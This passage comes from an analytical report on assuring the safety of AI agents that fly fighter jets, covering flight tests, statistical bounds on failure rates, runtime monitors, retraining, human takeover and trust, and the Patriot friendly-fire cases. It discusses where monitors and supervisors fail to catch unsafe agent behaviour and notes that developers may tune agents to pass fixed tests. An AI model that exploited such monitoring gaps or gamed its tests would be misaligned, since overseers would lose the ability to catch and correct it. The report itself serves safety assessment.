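|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A | ACE agents against simulated opponents | WVR |
| December 2022 | X-62A | AACO agents against simulated opponents | BVR |
| September 2023 | X-62A | ACE agents against a crewed F-16 | WVR |
| Announced February 2026 | X-62A | Have Remy missile evasion | Neither |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Infrared-guided intercepts of a T-38 | Not stated |
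| Announced July 2026 | VENOM F-16 | Flight under an agent's control | Not stated |
| October 2026 | Two FQ-44As | Coordinated combat manoeuvres | BVR |
| Announced November 2026 | Gripen E | Combat scenarios flown by Saab's agents | BVR |

In the Have Remy project, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on an agent that evades missiles. The Aviationist reports that this was the first time a Lockheed Martin AI system had directly controlled the X-62A. The students defined the scenario, helped train the agent and flew it through more than 100 test points. The company said it ran billions of simulated missions and could train the agent in hours. Its engineers also used flight data to correct the simulation.

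Lockheed Martin described the transfer to real flight as robust but did not say how often the agent would have survived. Have Remy's monitoring software may be more relevant to a safety case. It measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, so if the two began to diverge, the crew could stop the test before the jet reached a limit. The monitor could also support the claim that the aircraft and conditions match those in the simulations used as evidence. It would not detect a dangerous manoeuvre that the agent also performed in simulation.

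The April 2026 tests, called HAVE HEAT, began to address the agents' dependence on data from the opponent. An agent used a live infrared sensor to guide the X-62A into position against a T-38 training jet. This kind of sensor measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance, so the agent had much less complete information than in the ACE dogfights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights.

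An intercept is usually easier than a dogfight because the aircraft only has to reach a good position. The announced results do not show that the sensor could follow an opponent through a merge or a hard turn, when the opponent may pass out of view. A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed another developer's agent on the X-62A and tested constraints meant to keep agents within limits set by their operators. The aircraft will also get a radar, which will let researchers combine the two sensors, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

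Standard F-16s can now serve as test aircraft too. The Air Force and DARPA have modified several under the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme. The modification connects an agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an agent had flown one of the modified jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

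Leaving the core software unchanged should help the safety case, because much of the evidence about the standard F-16 should still apply. The team would need to show that the new connection cannot send harmful commands and that the pilot's switch back to human control always works. Agents developed on the X-62A would also need new tests, since a standard F-16 cannot imitate their simulator.

DARPA will use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. According to Search, AIR's agents will have to work with incomplete and uncertain information, and VENOM should give them data from the jet's own sensors. This should make the tests more realistic than the ACE dogfights, but failures will be harder to explain. If an agent turns towards the wrong aircraft, the cause could be the radar,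 the software that combines the sensor data, or the policy.

Sweden has also flown agents on an operational type of fighter. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that the manufacturer Saab had flown its own agents on the Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios. The agents had accumulated millions of simulated flight hours. Saab said the Gripen E's software let it do this without building a special test aircraft. It also said safety was part of the development process from the start, but this describes its method and is not a test result.

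The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft have no safety pilot aboard. In February 2026, Anduril and Shield AI announced that a YFQ-44A, Anduril's prototype, had switched between the two companies' autonomy software during one flight and completed test points with both (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs*, 2026). In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time, according to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026).

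On 26 October, two FQ-44As flew in formation and manoeuvred together over the Nevada Test and Training Range, using Shield AI's Hivemind software. An operator on the ground gave general instructions without having to guide them continuously. The headline of the Greek report *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) called this dogfighting, but the article places the manoeuvres beyond visual range. Shield AI had prepared for this kind of teamwork with two BQM-177A target drones over a sea range in California. Shield AI (2026) says the drones defended patrol areas against computer-generated attackers while a simulated F-18 took part.

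These flights are good evidence that uncrewed fighters can coordinate their movements in the air. They are weaker evidence about learned agents, because autonomy software such as Hivemind can combine learned policies with hand-written rules, and a reviewer would need to know which of these controlled the aircraft. They also cannot replace the ACE record on close combat, because opponents at the merge cannot agree on a plan to stay apart, as friendly aircraft can.

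### Chinese flight tests

Much less is public about Chinese work. According to FLYING, Chinese military researchers had reportedly run a similar test, with an AI system flying one aircraft and a person on the ground controlling the other, by March 2023, six months before the X-62A fought a crewed F-16.

If the report is accurate, China may have been first to fly an AI-controlled aircraft in mock combat against a human opponent. The American claim to be first concerns full-size fighters with a pilot aboard the opposing jet, so both accounts could be true. The Chinese test would have needed a much simpler safety case, because a collision between two uncrewed aircraft need not injure anyone. FLYING does not give the aircraft types, the distances or the safety rules, so the test adds almost nothing to the evidence on whether an agent can safely fight near a crewed jet.

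## Working out how much evidence is enough

A clean test record cannot show that an agent never fails, but it does limit how often the agent could be failing. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of its flights, and each flight is independent of the others. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is

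p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With it, 300 flights without a violation give 95% confidence that the agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of flights.

DARPA reported no violations in the 21 flights of the X-62A campaign, which gives an exact upper bound on the violation rate of about 13% per flight. An agent that broke a rule in one flight out of eight, on average, would still have had a 6% chance of completing all 21 without a violation. The bound also assumes that the agent stayed the same, but engineers revised the software throughout the campaign.

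Counting smaller units can make the record look much better than it is. An agent that sends 50 commands a second would send more than five million in 21 flights of 90 minutes each. The rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a million commands. But each command is nearly the same as the one before, so the commands are not independent trials. Several fights in one flight also share a pilot, software and weather. Assessors can allow for this dependence, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that they need not assume independence.

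### Comparing the record with crewed aircraft

Air forces count accidents per 100,000 flying hours. In fiscal 2023, the US Air Force's rate of Class A mishaps, its most serious category, was 1.18 for crewed aircraft and 2.91 for uncrewed ones, according to Air Force Times. The crewed figure covers transports as well as fighters, so the F-16's rate would be a closer comparison for a dogfighting agent.

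The rule of three also applies to flight hours. Showing that the serious accident rate is below 3 per 100,000 hours, close to the uncrewed figure, takes about 100,000 hours without such an accident. One jet making two 90-minute flights every day would need about 90 years. The 21 flights would total about 32 hours at 90 minutes each. An accident-free record of that length is consistent with a rate as high as 9,500 per 100,000 hours, roughly 8,000 times the crewed rate.

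A single accident would raise the required test time to about 158,000 hours. Even an agent whose true accident rate was 1 per 100,000 hours, a third of the allowed rate, would have only a 37% chance of completing 100,000 hours without an accident.

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 250 hours a year, would reach 100,000 hours in four years. However, someone would have to approve the fleet before this evidence existed, and nobody could change the software during those four years.

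### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

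One possible shortcut is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, removing six faults cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a falling rate of takeovers by human drivers helps a self-driving car company plan its tests but is not a suitable basis for a safety claim. The same caution applies to a falling number of interventions by safety pilots.

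The second shortcut is redundancy. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together extremely rarely. But independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also point out that if joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

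The earlier estimate that a policy and its monitor would together allow one breach in a million fights depends on the same assumption. Checking that rate directly would take three million fights without a breach.

Butler and Finelli's strongest conclusion concerns rates below one failure in ten million hours, which they call ultrareliability. The Air Force's crewed accident rate falls in their "moderate" range, where measurement is possible but expensive. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues for quantifying software reliability where possible because the numbers help show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore demonstrates the calculation in one meaningful case, but thinks it unlikely to be practical in every case.

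### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Three million fights are feasible in a simulator, but the result then depends on whether the simulator correctly models whatever causes the failure. Suppose a million simulated fights without a breach put the breach rate below 3 in a million. If there is also a 1% chance that the simulator misses something that would cause a breach in 1 of every 100 real fights, the overall estimate rises to about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the simulator, so simulating another million fights would barely lower the estimate.

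Engineers can reduce the doubt by predicting the result before each flight and comparing the prediction with what the jet does, especially near the safety limits. This works well for hazards that depend mainly on measurable physics, such as the height a jet loses in a pull-out. It is much less convincing for the reactions of a human opponent or for a sensor fault that has never happened in flight.

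Ordinary simulation also spends most of its time on fights where nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second program to cause failures. The program chooses the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors, late data and the opponent's deviations from its usual behaviour. A typical reward is

reward = log(probability of the chosen events) + bonus for a breach

Adaptive stress testing uses a logarithm to penalise unlikely events, so it looks for the most probable route to a breach, whereas an adversarial opponent looks for the worst case, however improbable. The method is a sound way to find faults that engineers can fix, but it does not estimate how often those faults occur. If it finds no faults, the search may have been too weak.

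Importance sampling estimates the breach rate by making a dangerous condition common in simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose the position data drops out at the merge in one fight out of 10,000, and the agent then breaches the separation limit 2% of the time. The true rate of such breaches is two per million fights, so ordinary simulation would need about 50 million fights to see 100 of them.

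The testers could instead cause a dropout in half of 10,000 fights and see about 100 breaches. Dropouts are now 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each breach counts as 1/5,000:

100 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 2 in a million

This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but its accuracy depends on the assumed dropout rate. If dropouts happen ten times as often as assumed, so do the breaches they cause. The tests may also completely miss breaches whose causes the testers did not think to make more common. The method therefore suits equipment faults with known frequencies, but no such frequency exists for an opponent who can deliberately choose the worst case.

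### Using evidence from before the flights

The rule of three does not use anything engineers knew before the first flight. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update the prior with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can make it more optimistic than the evidence justifies.

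Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate meets a demanding engineering goal ε. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. With no failures in *T* hours, the confidence that the rate is below a required level *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ᵀ / [θ(1 − ε)ᵀ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵀ]

The table applies the formula to a required rate of 3 per 100,000 hours and a goal ten times better:

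| Confidence before flying that the agent meets the goal | Accident-free hours needed for 95% confidence in the required rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 109,000 |
| 80% | 58,000 |
| 90% | 28,000 |
| 94% | 7,000 |

Strong prior evidence can greatly reduce the flying needed, but a few flights add almost nothing to it. For example, 32 accident-free hours would raise a confidence of 90% to only 90.01%. The argument therefore depends on how the assessor justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. Learned dogfighting agents have no such history, though simple monitors may have some.

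The assessor also needs to know what went wrong in earlier tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest result. An outside reviewer of the X-62A who does not know how often the automatic safety trips switched an agent off would have to allow for the worst plausible number.

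### Moving the claim to a simpler monitor

A monitor is easier to test than an agent because testers can create the situations in which it has to act. Butler and Finelli found that testers can measure even extremely low failure rates if a system rarely receives an input and each test is quick. A ground-collision monitor partly fits, since pilots may go years without needing it but testers can trigger it many times a day. Tests of Auto GCAS on the F-16 included about 1,600 automatic recoveries. If all of them succeeded and were representative, the failure rate would be below 0.2% per recovery.

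The accident rate also depends on how often the agent needs rescuing. If the monitor fails once in 1,000 rescues, an agent that needs one every hour would crash 100 times in 100,000 hours. To stay below 3 crashes, the agent would have to need rescuing no more than about once every 33 hours.

Engineers can also avoid assuming that the policy and monitor fail independently. Suppose the policy commands a breach in one fight out of 1,000, and the engineers are 99% confident that the monitor has no dangerous fault at all. In the worst case, a faulty monitor misses every dangerous command. The chance of a breach in the next fight is then at most

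1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

This is ten times worse than the earlier figure of one in a million, but it is easier to defend because whether the monitor has a fault does not depend on which fight comes next. The engineers still have to justify the 99%, which is realistic only if the monitor is simple enough to verify completely.

Moving the claim in this way is sound for the ground, range boundaries and load limits. It is much weaker for collisions, because whether even a perfect monitor can prevent one depends on what the opponent does.

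### How much evidence survives retraining

Retraining can change every number in the network, so engineers cannot isolate the affected part as they might after editing a few lines of code. The altitude losses after PHANG-MAN's last day of training may have been chance, but they show why the tests need repeating after retraining.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies how far an older system's record can support claims about its replacement. Suppose the record gives 95% confidence that the old agent meets a target, and engineers are 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the new agent meets the target. A longer record could remove the 5% doubt about the old agent, but not the 10% doubt about the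 change. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues more generally that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old record.

Some parts of a safety case do survive. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a way to find them. It identifies the parts of the argument that a change leaves intact, then checks which evidence still supports them, working from the individual pieces of evidence up to the top claim. Applied to the seven claims for a dogfighting agent, this approach might give:

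| Claim | Does the old evidence still hold after retraining? |
|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Mostly, but new tactics may add hazards |
| The stated limits are safe | Yes |
| The policy rarely commands a breach | No |
| The monitor prevents breaches | Proofs and timing tests hold, but the new policy may create different situations |
| The crew can recover from other failures | Only if those failures leave as much time as before |
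| No live weapon is aboard | Yes, with the usual inspection before each flight |
| The software and aircraft match those tested | No, until engineers update the records |

Regression tests check whether a change has brought back an old fault or created a new one. The team reruns a fixed set of fights, including every fight in which an earlier version failed. These tests usually catch large changes but can miss small ones. If retraining raised the breach rate from 1 to 3 in 10,000 fights, a set of 10,000 fights would still show at most one breach about 20% of the time. The team also needs new fights, because developers may have tuned the agent to pass the old ones.

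Configuration control ensures that the tested system is the one that flies. For a learned agent, the record should cover the network's parameters, the monitor, the autopilot settings, the computer and the simulator. A digital fingerprint of each file lets the ground crew check the software before take-off. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that a reliability claim about a language model state the version, the conditions of use and the changes that trigger a reassessment, and this advice applies equally well to an aircraft.

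Staged approval limits the harm if the evidence proves misleading. A retrained agent might repeat the simulator and hardware tests, fly against a simulated opponent, then fly against a crewed jet with a minimum separation of 2,000 feet before testers reduce it to 500. Each stage needs a pass mark set in advance. For example, 59 flights without a breach would support a claim that the breach rate is below 5%.

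Restarting the count after each failure weakens this test. If three successive versions each have a breach rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 14%. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including failed attempts by earlier versions.

### The YFQ-42A accident

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' uncrewed fighter for the CCA programme, crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a safety review traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software and resumed flights in May after a pause of about six weeks.

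The public account does not suggest that learned software caused the crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot, which handles the basic flying, is separate from the mission software that acts as the "AI pilot". Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, describes the autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design. Such autopilots normally use a model of the aircraft to work backwards from the desired motion to the control movements needed, so an error in the modelled weight or balance can produce the wrong movements.

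General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the company's standard autopilot had flown about 700,000 flights and 9.3 million hours, Trimble reports. But that autopilot flies long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one for high-g turns, so the older autopilot's record was little evidence that the new one was free of faults. The new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, though it is unclear whether this count includes flights after the accident. One failure in 43 flights would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 11%.

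The accident also matters for agents that rely on an autopilot. A learned policy could give a sensible command and still lose the aircraft if the software carrying out the command used the wrong aircraft weight. A monitor that used the same figure might not detect the error. The safety case therefore has to cover changes to fuel, weapons and flight control software, even if nobody retrains the agent.

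### When a higher loss rate is acceptable

An uncrewed aircraft can crash without killing a pilot, so an air force may reasonably accept more losses in return for lower cost or faster development. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the U.S. Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response to the crash supported the service's decision "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, 2026). He also said that an "85% solution" available today was better than a perfect one that never arrived (U.S. Air Force, *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*, 2026). Neither statement sets an acceptable loss rate, and the 85% does not measure safety.

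Losing an aircraft can still halt flight testing. Ten days after the crash, General Atomics had no date for resuming YFQ-42A flights (Wolfe, 2026, *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*). The wider programme kept moving because testing of the rival YFQ-44A continued, but a programme with one design and a few prototypes could have stopped. The Pentagon's system-safety standard also requires formal acceptance of the risk even when only the aircraft is at stake.

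The Air Force treated the risk to people differently from the risk to the aircraft. Flying's *GA-ASI’s Uncrewed Fighter Crashes in California, Halting Testing* reports that after the crash, a General Atomics spokesman said safeguards had "worked as intended" and no one was injured. The company later tested weapons in stages. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the Air Force as saying that flights with inert weapons first checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely.

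A single limit on losses would hide this distinction. Suppose a programme accepts 10 crashes per 100,000 hours. Over an empty range, perhaps one crash in 200 would kill someone, or 0.05 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. If the same aircraft flew mock combat against crewed jets and one crash in five was a fatal collision, there would be 2 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, which is higher than the Air Force's rate for all serious accidents in crewed aircraft.

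The programme therefore needs a separate limit for each hazard. It can accept more crashes inside a cleared range if they endanger only the uncrewed aircraft. But removing the pilot does not justify accepting more collisions with crewed jets, crashes outside the range, unintended weapon releases or attacks on the wrong aircraft.

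## Giving a person the means to supervise and take over

Most safety cases for learned agents rely at some point on a person who can stop the agent. Besides having the authority to do so, that person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act while the aircraft can still respond. A well-placed switch speeds up only the last step.

In military writing, a person "in the loop" must approve each action, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. Nobody can approve 50 stick movements a second, so anyone supervising a dogfighting agent's flying has to be on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working on US Army air defence, concludes that people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods, and that they detect and correct faults more slowly once they no longer do the task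 themselves.

### How long a takeover takes

The largest body of measurements comes from experiments with self-driving cars. Drivers typically need around three seconds to take over, though the average varies widely between experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or looking at another task.

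Aviation procedures allow similar response times. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend, procedures give them five seconds to act, and they do not have to work out what to do.

In the earlier head-on example, with the jets closing at 1,760 ft/s and the opponent flying straight on, a 7 g turn had to begin about 3,700 feet away. The person's response time adds to that distance:

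| Response time | Distance closed before the turn starts | Distance at which the person must see the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 seconds (the Navy's allowance for a pilot's reaction) | 600 feet | 4,300 feet |
| 3 seconds (typical of drivers) | 5,300 feet | 9,000 feet |
| 5 seconds (allowed for airline pilots) | 8,800 feet | 12,500 feet |

At 9,000 feet, a collision course and a pass that will miss by 500 feet differ by only about three degrees, and both aircraft may still be turning. A safety pilot who waits until the danger is obvious will usually be too late, but intervening at 9,000 feet will interrupt many passes that would have been safe.

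A fighter pilot who expects trouble and has a hand near the switch should respond faster than a driver. But a safety case also needs the slowest plausible response, and Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Many driving studies measure only the time until the driver first moves the controls, which may be before the driver understands the situation.

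A quick response can also be the wrong one. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex* describes an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in 2009 whose autopilot disconnected when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The pilot only needed to hold the existing pitch attitude but pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft stalled.

### Where the supervisor sits

The person might be a safety pilot in the same jet, a pilot in another fighter or an operator on the ground. The table gives a rough assessment of what each could prevent:

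| Hazard | Safety pilot aboard | Pilot in another fighter | Operator on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision at the merge | Only by breaking off early | Only by calling off the pass beforehand | Only by calling off the pass beforehand |
| Hitting the ground | Often, if the fight stays above 5,000 feet | Rarely | Rarely |
| Leaving the range | Yes | Yes, if free to watch the map | Yes, while the link works |
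| Overstressing the jet | Rarely, because load builds too quickly | No | No |
| Attacking the wrong aircraft | Sometimes, by eye | Sometimes, with the fighter's own sensors | Sometimes, with a wider picture of the battle |

The safety pilot has the best chance of preventing a crash because they can feel the jet move, look outside and use the controls directly. A switch such as the one in the VENOM F-16s lets the pilot take over with a flick. But the hard turns that might require a takeover also press the pilot into the seat and make it difficult to look around.

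A pilot in another fighter is better placed to choose an agent's targets than to correct its flying. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) at the University of Iowa tested this arrangement with Lockheed Martin. A "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together against two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. The test is good evidence that one person can give such orders in flight, but it gives little evidence of whether that person could have stopped a bad manoeuvre. A fighter pilot would also have to fly and defend a jet while giving orders.

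For an operator on the ground, the communication link adds a delay. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels at least 72,000 km, which takes 0.24 seconds. Receiving a picture and sending a command back takes almost half a second before any processing. In that time, two jets approaching head-on close by about 850 feet. A direct radio link is much faster, but the operator still needs time to respond.

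The link may also fail, or an enemy may jam it, so someone has to decide in advance what the agent will do without it. This is fairly simple in mock combat, where the agent can stop manoeuvring, separate and fly to an assigned block of altitude. In war, an enemy could use jamming to drive off an agent that always went home, but nobody could control one that carried on attacking without the link.

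A reasonable compromise is to let the agent manoeuvre defensively and leave the area, but not start a new attack. Permission to attack could expire every few seconds unless the supervisor's station renewed it, so a lost link would end it automatically. Renewal would have to depend on someone watching, because otherwise the agent could keep its permission to attack while unsupervised.

### Trusting the agent the right amount

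A supervisor can fail by trusting the agent too much or too little. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, adapts a definition that compares three probabilities: the chance that the agent will succeed at a task (P_auto), the chance that the pilot would (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of P_auto (P_trust).

over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

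A pilot over-trusts an agent if the pilot would succeed 95% of the time and the agent 90%, but the pilot believes the agent succeeds 99% of the time. The pilot will then leave the agent in control when taking over would be safer. Calibrated trust means neither over-trusting nor under-trusting the agent, and it can require telling a pilot to trust the agent less.

At the merge, P_man has to be the chance of success for a pilot who takes over at that moment, perhaps startled and with two seconds left. That chance may be far lower than if the same pilot had flown the whole pass. Leaving a mediocre agent in control can then be the better choice, even if the pilot is the better flyer.

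Needless takeovers are also risky. Suppose an agent flies one head-on pass in 1,000 dangerously, and the safety pilot takes over in 99% of the dangerous passes and 2% of the safe ones. In 1,000 passes, the pilot makes about one necessary takeover and 20 needless ones. If more than about 5% of the needless takeovers create a new danger, such as by turning into the opponent's path, the pilot does more harm than good. With an agent ten times safer, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A safer agent therefore needs a supervisor who is better at telling dangerous passes from safe ones, but that supervisor will get less practice at real emergencies.

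### What ACE learned about pilots' trust

The ACE programme tried to measure whether pilots trusted an agent enough to look away while it flew their jet. Much of this work used the University of Iowa's L-29 jet trainers. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a test pilot sat in the back seat while another pilot flew combat manoeuvres and played the part of the AI. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses.

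In the main experiment of *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots took part in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while monitoring the agent in a dogfight. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and task performance. They identified three possible signs of trust: how often the pilot disengaged the agent, how often the pilot looked up to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. These signs matched the pilots' answers to standard trust questionnaires.

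This is useful evidence that researchers can measure trust during a flight. It does not show that the pilots trusted the agent the right amount, because Highland and colleagues left it to later work to classify the pilots' trust as appropriate trust, over-trust or under-trust.

Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, asked six Test Pilot School students to judge an agent's behaviour in dogfights. The students' ratings changed with the difficulty of the opponent, so an opinion a pilot forms in easy fights may not hold in hard ones. A human pilot carried out the agent's directions in these flights. This makes the experiments safer, but the pilot may smooth out or refuse the strange commands that a supervisor most needs to catch.

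In January 2023 the programme also used simulators to compare pilots' judgements with the agents', and DARPA planned trust flights in the X-62A for later that year.

Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, proposed tracking hours flown per disengagement, much as car companies count miles per disengagement. Javorsek also argued for introducing automation in small steps with a person on the loop, and warned that the Air Force was trying to skip this stage with one test aircraft and very few flight hours. The argument for small steps is sound, but the measure is flawed because a pilot who trusts the agent too much will rarely disengage it, so the figure can improve even if the agent gets no safer.

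A better test would introduce faults without warning in a simulator and record when the pilot first looks, correctly identifies the problem and moves the controls. As with test flights, 59 faults handled without a failure would support a claim that pilots fail less than 5% of the time. Even this test would overestimate how well pilots respond, because those who have met several faults in a week expect another.

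### How many aircraft one person can direct

If an aircraft can safely go unwatched for 60 seconds and each check takes 10 seconds, one person can supervise at most (60 + 10)/10 = 7 aircraft. In a close fight, where an aircraft can safely go unwatched for only three seconds, the maximum falls to 1.3, so one person cannot supervise even two. The real limit is lower, because several aircraft may need help at once.

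Recent experiments have mostly involved slower decisions. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator. Participants commanded four CCAs and had to find and attack air-defence radars among decoys. A tablet showed a confidence level that each contact was real, based on the drones' combined sensor data, and participants could check the data from individual drones.

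Participants rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the advice was good or started well, and at 2.4 where it was bad or started badly. They also identified fewer contacts correctly in the missions with bad or badly starting advice. When the accuracy of the advice changed partway through a mission, their trust did not change significantly. A supervisor who has watched an agent fly three good passes might likewise be slow to notice that the fourth is going wrong.

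PsyPost describes another simulator study in which pilots watched four CCAs for errors while choosing one to make a strike. Each study used a fixed number of aircraft, so neither shows that four is the limit, and neither involved a dogfight. Together with the arithmetic, they suggest that one person might direct several aircraft towards a fight but could not supervise the flying of more than one during it.

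### Showing what the agent is about to do

A supervisor could respond sooner if the agent's intentions were visible. Taylor's team designed a helmet display with three cues: whether the agent was on the offensive or defensive, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the direction and strength of its next hard turn. Pilots found the first cue useful, and some wanted it shown only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably, and the turn warning did not fully work in time for the evaluation. The designers also had to slow the display down because the agent reassessed the fight several times a second.

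The turn warning matters most for preventing a collision and is probably the hardest to get right. An agent such as PHANG-MAN does not search ahead, so it has no stored plan for the next three seconds. Software can predict its path by simulating the fight, but the prediction depends on what the opponent does and will be least reliable at the merge.

Directing the pilot's attention may be more practical. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for this in live combat manoeuvres, with simulated agents nominally in control. With the system on, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. These results are promising, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable. For a safety case, it matters more whether pilots caught more of the agent's mistakes.

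### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew, even though trained people were supervising the system both times.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew noticed the aircraft at once, because a symbol on their screen marked it as a radar-seeking missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

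The failure lay in understanding and deciding. The computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider air picture. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was one of a pair and the other aircraft's transponder worked, which could have led a better-informed battery crew to override the computer.

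The crew's training made matters worse by teaching them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado. Their supervision failed even though, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

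Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley recounts how this safeguard also failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

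The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, half its alarms would have been false. Training crews to trust every alarm might suit a massive missile attack, but it was dangerous with so many friendly aircraft flying.

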